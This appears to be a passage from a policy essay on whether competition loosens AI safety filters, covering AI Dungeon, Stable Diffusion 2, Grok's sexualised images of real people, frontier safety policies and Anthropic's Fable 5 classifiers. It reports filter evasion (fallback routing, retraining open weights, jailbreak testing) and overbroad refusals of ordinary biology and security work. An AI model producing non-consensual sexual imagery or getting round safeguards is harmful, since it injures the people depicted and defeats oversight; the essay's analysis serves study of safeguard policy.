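The new filter soon blocked harmless text. Some players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without getting a warning. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes keyword searches, which would explain the error, since matching words alone can easily flag the phrase as a child's age. Latitude admitted in a blog post, quoted by Vice, that it had switched the filter on without telling players. Its moderators were also reading private stories. Some of the anger was about rules that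 did not exist yet. Utah Business quotes a player who thought almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content but expected Latitude to keep extending the censorship.

In August 2021, Latitude and OpenAI agreed that the game would stop blocking players whose text triggered OpenAI's filter and would instead send their requests to one of Latitude's own models. This was an early version of a fallback, in which a company passes a blocked request to a less capable model rather than refusing it. OpenAI's filter could stay as strict as before, but players could now get around its broader restrictions automatically. A common standard that regulated each model separately would not prevent this, so the standard would need to cover the whole product.

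Latitude has since loosened its rules on lawful content much further. In AI Dungeon's current guidebook, it promises that nobody moderates private single-player stories. The remaining filter covers output that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. The game generates several continuations at a time, so if one fails the filter, the player can get another. This lets Latitude enforce a narrow rule without interrupting the game, and a player who typed something innocent may never notice a false positive.

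Players who disliked AI Dungeon's 2021 filter could switch to NovelAI, a competing storytelling service that opened that year. The competition argument predicts such switching, but there are no reliable figures on how many players moved. Those who did may have left because moderators read private stories, not because the filter was too strict. The episode is therefore only weak evidence that a clumsy filter makes customers leave, though it is good evidence that such a filter makes them angry.

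Competition didn't cause the original tightening either. OpenAI's demand worked rather like a common minimum standard, except that a private supplier imposed it on a business customer. OpenAI had that power only while Latitude had no other model to use. Once Latitude could send requests elsewhere, it could keep the ban it agreed with and drop the broader restrictions it didn't. Its players' complaints seem enough to explain that choice, though Latitude may also have worried about losing players to NovelAI.

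### Stable Diffusion 2: removing images from the training data

In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2, an open-weight model that generates images from text. Users could bypass any filter on requests, so Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data to keep the model from learning to produce them.

The images came from a huge collection compiled by the nonprofit LAION, which also supplied an automatic detector. The detector gave each image a "p_unsafe" score between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely the image was to be unsafe. Stability AI discarded every image that scored above 0.1, so even an image rated 80% likely to be harmless was removed. The model's documentation, as reproduced by Microsoft Azure, calls this cut-off "conservative".

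Fortune (2022) reported that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users the company had to prevent either images of children or pornographic images, because a model able to make both was a recipe for disaster. An image model can combine things it learned separately, so the restriction on lawful adult content also protected children, and Stability AI could not loosen it without weakening that protection. A filter on requests can at least try to distinguish lawful adult content from sexual images of children.

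Users protested the restrictions. The technology news site The Decoder quotes a moderator of Unstable Diffusion, an online community opposed to them, who argued that nobody restricts what an artist's brush can draw. Mostaque replied that users could train the model further on sexual images themselves. He thereby answered the complaint about artistic freedom, but also conceded that the restrictions would not stop anyone willing to do some extra work.

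A second complaint was that the model had become worse at drawing human figures of any kind. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, the detector was cautious about pictures of people, so the strict cut-off had removed many ordinary ones. Each such false positive in the training data makes the model slightly worse for everyone who uses it, whereas a wrongly blocked request affects one user once.

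Stability AI released version 2.1 on December 7, a few weeks after version 2.0. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) lists "less restrictive dataset filtering" among the improvements. PromptLayer, a software company that publishes summaries of models, gives the new cut-off as 0.98 in its entry on the smaller of the two 2.1 models. The documentation for 2.1 still mentions 0.1, probably because Stability AI built on the model it had trained on the strictly filtered images. For the smaller version, it trained that model for another 220,000 steps with the looser filter.

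A few example scores show the difference between the two cut-offs. The second column assumes the detector's estimates were accurate.

| Detector's score | Unsafe images among those with this score | Cut-off of 0.1 | Cut-off of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 20 | Kept | Kept |
| 0.20 | 1 in 5 | Removed | Kept |
| 0.90 | 9 in 10 | Removed | Kept |
| 0.99 | 99 in 100 | Removed | Removed |

Among images that scored 0.20, the strict cut-off had removed four harmless ones for every unsafe one. The looser cut-off restored these images, which should have helped with human figures. But it also restored images that scored 0.90, most of which were probably the kind the first filter was meant to exclude. A cut-off of 0.5 would have restored most of the harmless images and far fewer of the unsafe ones. By Mostaque's argument, the change also weakened the protection of children, although it's hard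 to say by how much, since only the last part of training used the looser filter.

Users who wanted fewer restrictions would have had little reason to leave Stability AI for OpenAI or Midjourney, two of its main commercial rivals. The Unstable Diffusion moderator complained about the restrictive rules of all three companies. These users' best alternative was the first version of Stable Diffusion, which anyone who had downloaded it could keep using. A company that releases open-weight models competes with its own past releases, so a stricter new version has to be good enough to make people give up the old one. A common standard would not have relieved this competitive pressure, because downloaded copies of a model cannot be recalled.

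### Grok: sexualised images of real people

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It also has an account on Musk's social network X, where users can publicly ask it questions or request images. In 2025, xAI promoted a "spicy mode" for making sexual images and video. A company can limit such a mode to fictional adults, which would be the first kind of loosening. But in December 2025, Grok's image generation and editing features became available to all users, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users could now give Grok a photo of a real person and ask for a sexualised version, and Grok's account would post the result publicly.

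Musk drew attention to the feature on December 31 by sharing a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted the images Grok posted before and after this for the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, using data from a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about fourteen times as many.

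Two organisations estimated how many of the images were sexual. The second was the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that Musk sued in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January.

| | *New York Times* | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from January 1–7 | Random sample of 20,000, from about 11 days |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
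| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

The *Times* used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, and reporters then checked a selection by hand. CCDH also used AI to sort its sample, and multiplied the shares it found by the number of images Grok had made. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classified 12,995 of the 20,000 images as sexualised and that 101 appeared to show children.

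Sampling error hardly affects the first of these figures, because a random sample of 20,000 gives a share of 65% to within about one percentage point. The estimate for images of children is less certain. Scaling up the 101 cases in the sample gives about 23,000 images, but with so few cases, the true number could easily be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000, even if CCDH classified every image correctly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats CCDH's estimate as a minimum and its broad category of images as a legal category.

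The definitions affect how to interpret the estimate more than chance does. CCDH counted images of people in swimwear or underwear, including pictures like Musk's of himself in a bikini, and did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. The 3 million is therefore not a count of victims or of illegal images. Even a small fraction of it would still be very large, since one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people held 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues.

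#### What xAI changed

On January 8, X limited Grok's image generation to users who paid for certain premium features, which greatly reduced the number of images. Requiring payment probably deters some abuse because paying users are easier to identify, but it doesn't protect the people in the photos from users who pay. On January 14, X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to make images of real people in bikinis or other revealing clothing. It also blocked the feature in places where it was illegal, Particle.news reports.

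The second restriction only partly protected people who had not consented. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. More importantly, the restriction covered Grok's account on X but not its separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Public embarrassment had evidently done more to change the account on X than the app and website.

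The problem continued after January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests in which Grok produced sexualised images even though the users had said in their requests that the people pictured did not consent. Those requests contained information that a filter can't easily detect from a photo.

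xAI is now part of Musk's company SpaceX, under the name SpaceXSI. In its response to the lawsuits, SpaceXSI blames "bad actors" for misusing the tool, and maintains that it tightened protections promptly and that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place in Grok.

#### Whether looseness brought in users

On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. Bier did not mention the images, and other events may have contributed, but the timing is consistent with the images having raised engagement. People were certainly using Grok's image tool far more than before.

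It is much less clear that Grok kept these users or took them from competitors. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for the last quarter of 2025, but comparable figures for the following months are lacking. In Zou's June 2026 survey, only 2% of AI assistant users called Grok their main one, which suggests that any lasting gain was modest, at least in the United States. Many of the people who came to X in January may have later returned to their usual assistant.

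### How regulators responded

Several countries banned Grok in January, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, and governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. After these fast early reactions, the formal cases have moved slowly.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a case against X on January 12 under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February, Ofcom concluded that it had no jurisdiction over xAI in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom could therefore investigate how X handled the images Grok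 posted there, but had much less power over the company that made the model.

On October 14, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that had let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still lists the case as open, with an update due by the end of the year. Ofcom has not yet issued even provisional findings that X broke the law.

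In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the deepfakes had violated Canadian privacy law, according to The Canadian Press' *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23 under state consumer protection laws.

The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, was still undecided in early December. The act requires X to assess the risks its service creates. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Self-assessment is of little use if the company can leave out the riskiest part of its product.

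Since December 2, a new rule in the EU's AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) explains that the ban applies to general chatbots and image generators as well as to apps built for the purpose, unless they have sufficient technical safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such safeguards.

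This is a small example of a common floor. Every provider that sells in the EU has to protect people who have not consented, but each can choose its own filter and its own policy on lawful images of invented adults. The same law's requirements for the most capable models concern other dangers and raise separate questions.

The floor has two weak points. First, companies don't yet know how good a safeguard has to be, because the Commission's guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until January 8, 2027. OpenAI and Google, for instance, block requests for nude images of people, but Koever notes that users can get around these blocks. Second, some providers may ignore the law. The day after it took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular websites for making such images were still accessible in the EU.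 The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their app stores, search results and social networks. This is probably a better way to reach small operators than fining each one.

Open-weight models are a harder case because anyone can change them. AlgorithmWatch, a German advocacy group, warned that holding their developers liable for every misuse would stifle research and leave the market to a few large companies. This repeats the argument that uniform rules concentrate the market, and the EU took account of it. Under its rules, someone who removes the safeguards from an open model counts as the developer of a new system and bears the liability. That seems fair, though it will be difficult to enforce against somebody who runs the altered model at home.

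### Competition or the owner's choice?

Virginia's lawsuit alleges that competition led the company to remove standard safeguards "to push its lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. This motive is believable, because a provider with few customers can win many from its rivals and has few to lose if they retaliate. French prosecutors suspect that Musk may have encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a report in *Le Monde* that Vergnolle cites. No court has ruled on either allegation.

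Being behind competitors can't be the whole explanation. Google's Gemini was the main assistant for less than half as many people as ChatGPT in Zou's survey, yet Google blocks requests of this kind. Musk also promoted the feature personally, and his company spent little on preventing abuse. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents. Competition probably made loose filters more attractive, but Musk's preferences seem to better explain why his company chose them when others in a similar position did not.

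If there were a race to the bottom, Grok's competitors would probably have loosened their filters too. The most likely example is OpenAI, which announced in October 2025 that it would allow erotica for adults. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the plan by arguing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). OpenAI may well have noticed that xAI was already offering sexual content. But it planned to offer only lawful material, to adults who could show their age, and did not propose to drop protection for people in photographs.

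OpenAI has not carried out the plan either. By September 2026 it had postponed the adult mode several times and no longer had a launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. ChatGPT had become stricter for teenagers. In August, OpenAI began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a version without romantic language, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). In November, it released a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, along with guidance for other developers. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presents the release as part of a wider effort across organisations.

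OpenAI thus didn't follow Grok in the way that mattered most, even though no regulator had yet fined X over the Grok images and the EU's ban was months away. One likely reason is that Grok's own account had posted the images, so victims, journalists and governments knew at once whom to blame, and a competitor could expect the same treatment. In the two-firm game, a company that makes such images bears a large share of the harm through lawsuits, bans and bad publicity. Help with a cyberattack or a weapon is much harder to trace, so restraint over sexual images gives little reason to expect the same restraint with those requests.

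## Safety policies that let a developer loosen safeguards when a rival does

Help with a cyberattack or a weapon is hard to trace, so outsiders judging a company's safeguards against it rely heavily on the policies the company publishes. Under several of these policies, a company can cite a competitor's weak safeguards as a reason to require less of itself.

### What a frontier safety policy requires

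A frontier safety policy sets out how an AI company will test its most capable models for severe risks and respond to any it finds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea. Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve companies describe safeguards for the models they release. Nine also define capability thresholds, which are descriptions of dangerous things a model might become able to do.

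OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must stop developing it until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough.

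These obligations burden a company to very different degrees. A filter on a released model uses computing power and annoys some customers. A halt in development can leave a company without a competitive product next year, so it has far more reason to make a halt depend on what its rivals do. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies. A company can weaken its promise to halt development without loosening its filters, or the reverse.

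### OpenAI's clause and its four conditions

OpenAI added its clause on rivals in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires in a subject if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that subject without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first have "rigorously confirmed" the release, according to the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It must also judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and publicly acknowledge the change. Finally, it must keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

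OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival has released a similar model with weaker safeguards. Fortune (2025) left out the condition about safeguards when it reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, and OpenAI has not yet specified what safeguards they would need. For these models, lowering the requirement could therefore let OpenAI continue development it would otherwise have to stop.

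OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. Its Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes a recommendation, which leadership can reject. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, nevertheless welcomes the clause. Its author doesn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than a rival, but thinks that a promise to say so publicly is better than none, and that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. The review's larger complaint is that "sufficiently minimize" is so vague that the framework hardly constrains OpenAI anyway.

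Whenever the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's safeguards, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how well rivals protect their models. This provision is less noticed but may matter more, because the four conditions do not apply to it. OpenAI could accept a weaker filter from the start because a rival's filter is weak, without announcing an adjustment. It does promise to publish some information about the safeguards on any model above the High threshold.

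The clause appears to still be in force. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. That month it also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with laws in California and the EU. The new framework's criteria for accepting risk don't mention rivals, but OpenAI plans to keep using the older framework alongside it. It is less certain whether OpenAI has ever used the clause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's regular assessment of AI companies, lists weakened pledges among its key findings, but its summary doesn't mention OpenAI loosening safeguards in response to a rival.

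### The wording at other companies

Google's policy comes closest to OpenAI's, with fewer conditions. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google considers what similarly capable public models offer when it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. If those models have few protections, Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The passage does not require Google to announce such a judgement or to stay stricter than the rival. It concerns misuse, so it is directly relevant to filters. For models that might automate AI research, Google's list of considerations for judging deployment safeguards does not include rivals.

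In the version of Meta's framework that METR quotes, the thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Taken literally, this wording means that a model offering only what a rival's model already offers might never reach the threshold, and so would not require additional safeguards. Meta has since published a more detailed framework, so the wording may no longer apply.

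xAI (2026) doesn't mention rivals' safeguards in its rules for accepting risk. It promises to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it lists classifiers for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among its safeguards. But it applies these safeguards "as appropriate" and doesn't state how strict they must be. xAI could therefore loosen a filter without needing a rival as the justification.

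Anthropic has made the most visible change, but to its policy on development rather than filters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced this commitment with a plan for itself and industry-wide recommendations that it does not promise to follow alone. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

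Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate AI progress:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

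Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careful and others are not, which is the situation the competition argument is about. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances (Anthropic, 2026), but that freedom is worth much less to outsiders than a commitment to pause.

Anthropic's filters come under a separate plan. For chemical and biological weapons, it intends to maintain classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the filter it described in 2025. It expects to do this whatever other companies do. Anthropic can also argue that a model adds little to the risk that rivals already create, but it then has to publish how its safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role,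 the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve. On paper, Anthropic has left itself less room than Google to weaken its filters when a rival does, though it can rewrite its policy, as it did in February.

Anthropic's reasons for that change resemble the two-firm game. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Strict promises that a company enforces on itself have this defect, but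 an outside evaluator could remove it without weakening the promise.

People disagree about how firm the old promise was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, points out that earlier versions already let Anthropic drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He also accepts that Anthropic had given the impression that it was committed to pausing even if others did not. Some commenters thought that a promise to delay "if needed" would be a strange way to promise a delay only if others delayed too.

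### How safeguards could drift downward

OpenAI included the condition that it stay more protective than its rival "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". But OpenAI could meet that condition even if every company, including itself, loosened its safeguards.

Suppose two established firms have filters that block 90% and 80% of harmful requests, and both have adopted a clause like OpenAI's. A newcomer releases an equally capable model with a filter that blocks 50%. The second firm cites the newcomer and lowers its rate from 80% to 55%. The first firm then cites both and lowers its rate from 90% to 60%. Each is still "more protective" than the firm below it and can truthfully say so. If another newcomer later releases a comparable model with a filter that blocks 20%, the firms can lower their rates again.

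The condition on overall risk might stop developers from loosening their safeguards, depending on how they think attackers behave. The table gives the chance that an attacker gets help with one harmful request.

| | 90, 80 and 50 | 90, 55 and 50 | 60, 55 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker goes straight to the loosest product | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Attacker picks one product at random | 27% | 35% | 45% |
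| Attacker tries all three | 64% | 75% | 84% |

If every attacker knows which product is loosest, the two established firms can loosen without adding any risk. The argument for marginal-risk reasoning is that a strict filter prevents little harm if the same help is available elsewhere, but still blocks legitimate users. In the hypothetical example of a million requests, the strict setting blocked about 3,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stopped. If a rival then answered four in five of those harmful requests, the strict setting would block about 15,000 more harmless requests for each harmful one it kept from being answered. No sensible company would block that many to prevent a small harm.

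The other rows show how the risks from several providers can add up. Some attackers use whatever product they already have, and others try one after another. The last row assumes that the filters fail independently, but a prompt that gets past one filter may well get past the others, so the real increase would probably be smaller. Each firm could still consider the increase from its own step modest and go ahead, although the two steps together raise the random attacker's chance from 27% to 45%.

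The defence also requires the firms to know how strict the newcomer is. Suppose they think its filter blocks 50% when it actually blocks 70%. If they drop to 60% and 55%, they become the loosest in the market, and an attacker who goes straight to the loosest product succeeds 45% of the time instead of 30%. Such mistakes are likely. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its competitor scenarios applies. In Weidener and colleagues' biology tests, products with similar refusal rates differed a lot in how well they separated dangerous requests from harmless ones, so there may be no single answer to which product is more protective.

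Models above the same threshold can also differ in ability. If the first firm's model is much more helpful than the newcomer's, a 60% filter on it may leave more danger than a 50% filter on the weaker model. Comparing safeguards alone would miss this, though OpenAI's condition on overall risk should catch it.

A fixed reference point would prevent much of the drift. OpenAI already has one for biology capabilities. It compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release can't make a dangerous model count as harmless. It has no equivalent for safeguards, and severity scores that companies measure against rival models also lack a fixed reference point. If the two established firms had each promised never to go below 75, the second could have dropped only from 80 to 75. The newcomer would still be at 50 unless a common floor bound it too.

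### An experiment on falling behind

The drift example assumes that companies will loosen safeguards when their policies allow it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a comparable position. They paired 338 participants to play a race like the one in *Humans Are More Diverse*, with the same maximum risks of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In each round, choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, while choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each additional round.

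Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions, so the results that gave the paper its title are exploratory and need to be replicated.

The most robust pattern was that players imitated their opponents. In the two most detailed statistical models, a player's odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just done so. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, the probability of playing Unsafe would rise from 50% to about 65%.

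Falling behind had a less clear effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, each further step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one model, a barely significant result (p = 0.048). In another model, which left out how players had opened the game, the effect was smaller and not significant. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates instead suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

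The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a competitor's risky move than that being behind makes them reckless. It is only loosely comparable to companies choosing filters. Players risked their own winnings, whereas a weak filter mostly endangers strangers, which gives a company less reason to hold back. But a company also has to consider lawyers, regulators and its reputation, which the players did not. The players could also see exactly what their opponent had just done, which companies often can't.

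### The race to the top and the weakened pledges

People can also copy caution. In the experiment, players were more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had played Safe. Supporters of voluntary policies hope for a similar race to the top among companies, in which one adopts a better safeguard, shows that it is affordable, and so pressures the others to match it.

There is some evidence that developers copy stronger safety practices from each other. OpenAI notes in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. The number of companies with a frontier safety policy grew from one to twelve in a little over two years. Anthropic has committed to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could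 adopt it at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Critics can reply that companies have copied the form of these policies more readily than their strictness. METR's count records whether a policy contains a threshold or a condition for halting, not how demanding it is. Companies may also have written policies because of government pressure. Sixteen companies agreed to write them at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and California now requires large developers to publish one.

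The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades also support the critics. A panel of seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
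| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. The four companies with the best grades are the ones that weakened or dropped their pledges, partly because the others had promised less.

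That finding concerns pauses and is not evidence that the four companies loosened their filters. The overall grades don't measure how strict a product is either, because they reflect the panel's judgement on many other matters, such as whistleblower protection and whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. xAI received an F and Google DeepMind a C, yet Grok 4.3 refused more of the harmful prompts in Naphade and colleagues' test than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. xAI's current framework also took effect after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

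Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they support the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that all of them can verify. None has offered to go first, which is how firms behave in a Stag Hunt when they don't trust each other. Some of the 2026 industry proposals include shared thresholds for development as an attempt to create that trust.

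A race to the top seems more plausible for better classifiers than for pauses or strict thresholds. A company that copies a better classifier can keep selling its model and may even annoy fewer customers, as Anthropic did with its second design. Copying a pause gives competitors time to overtake the company, and copying a strict threshold may drive customers to a looser rival.

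## Claude Fable 5: a strict filter in a competitive market

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding weaknesses in software for general release, and gave it only to selected organisations that could use it for defence. Two months later, the company began selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever used. The release is an unusually well-documented case of a leading company setting its filters stricter than many of its users wanted. By November, Anthropic had tightened the filters once, after the US government intervened, and narrowed their scope twice, while customers complained about false positives.

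### What the filters blocked at launch

Anthropic launched two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 went on general sale with every filter switched on, and Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations with the cybersecurity filters off. Anthropic announced that Fable 5's classifiers would detect requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model, so the user lost much less than they would have with a refusal.

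For cybersecurity, Anthropic trained the classifiers to tell apart four categories of request.

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
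| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic blocks the high-risk category even though professionals do this work every day, because it often can't tell from the text of a request whether the sender is a hired tester or a criminal.

Much of the low-risk category falls within the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin is a buffer against jailbreaks. An attacker who gets slightly past the filter can only get answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway, and would have to get further past it to obtain anything dangerous.

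The border between the two middle categories depends partly on other companies' products. Anthropic wants to block searches for vulnerabilities that no other widely available model could find, and to allow searches that many models can do. The filter's rules therefore take marginal risk into account. When a rival releases a model that is better at finding vulnerabilities, some requests should move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one, and Anthropic can then allow them without departing from anything it has published.

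The biology filter was much cruder. On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough. In one test, its models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had never trained them for the task. The virus was a harmless type that doctors use to deliver gene therapy, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology at launch. It said its priority was to release Fable 5 safely and as soon as possible, even if the filters were too broad.

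Fable 5 complicates the two-firm game, in which loosening a filter is the quick and easy move, because its strict filter was the quicker option. A filter that blocks nearly every mention of biology is easy to build, whereas one that can tell a student's question from one that serves a weapons programme takes months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A company racing to release a model can therefore end up with a stricter filter than it would have chosen with more time.

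The launch filters seem to have been robust. Anthropic offered rewards to outside testers, who found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first round of testing. An outside partner sent Fable 5 simple harmful requests about cyberattacks and got no help, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

### What users lost

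According to Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, but some users saw them far more often than others. Someone who used Fable 5 to plan a marketing campaign might never see one, while a biologist would see one almost every time.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5. Vals AI, a testing company, found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56% when Vals AI counted them as failures, dropping it from second place to 94th. The same scoring change moved its result on Vals AI's overall index, which covers ordinary business tasks, by only about 0.2 percentage points.

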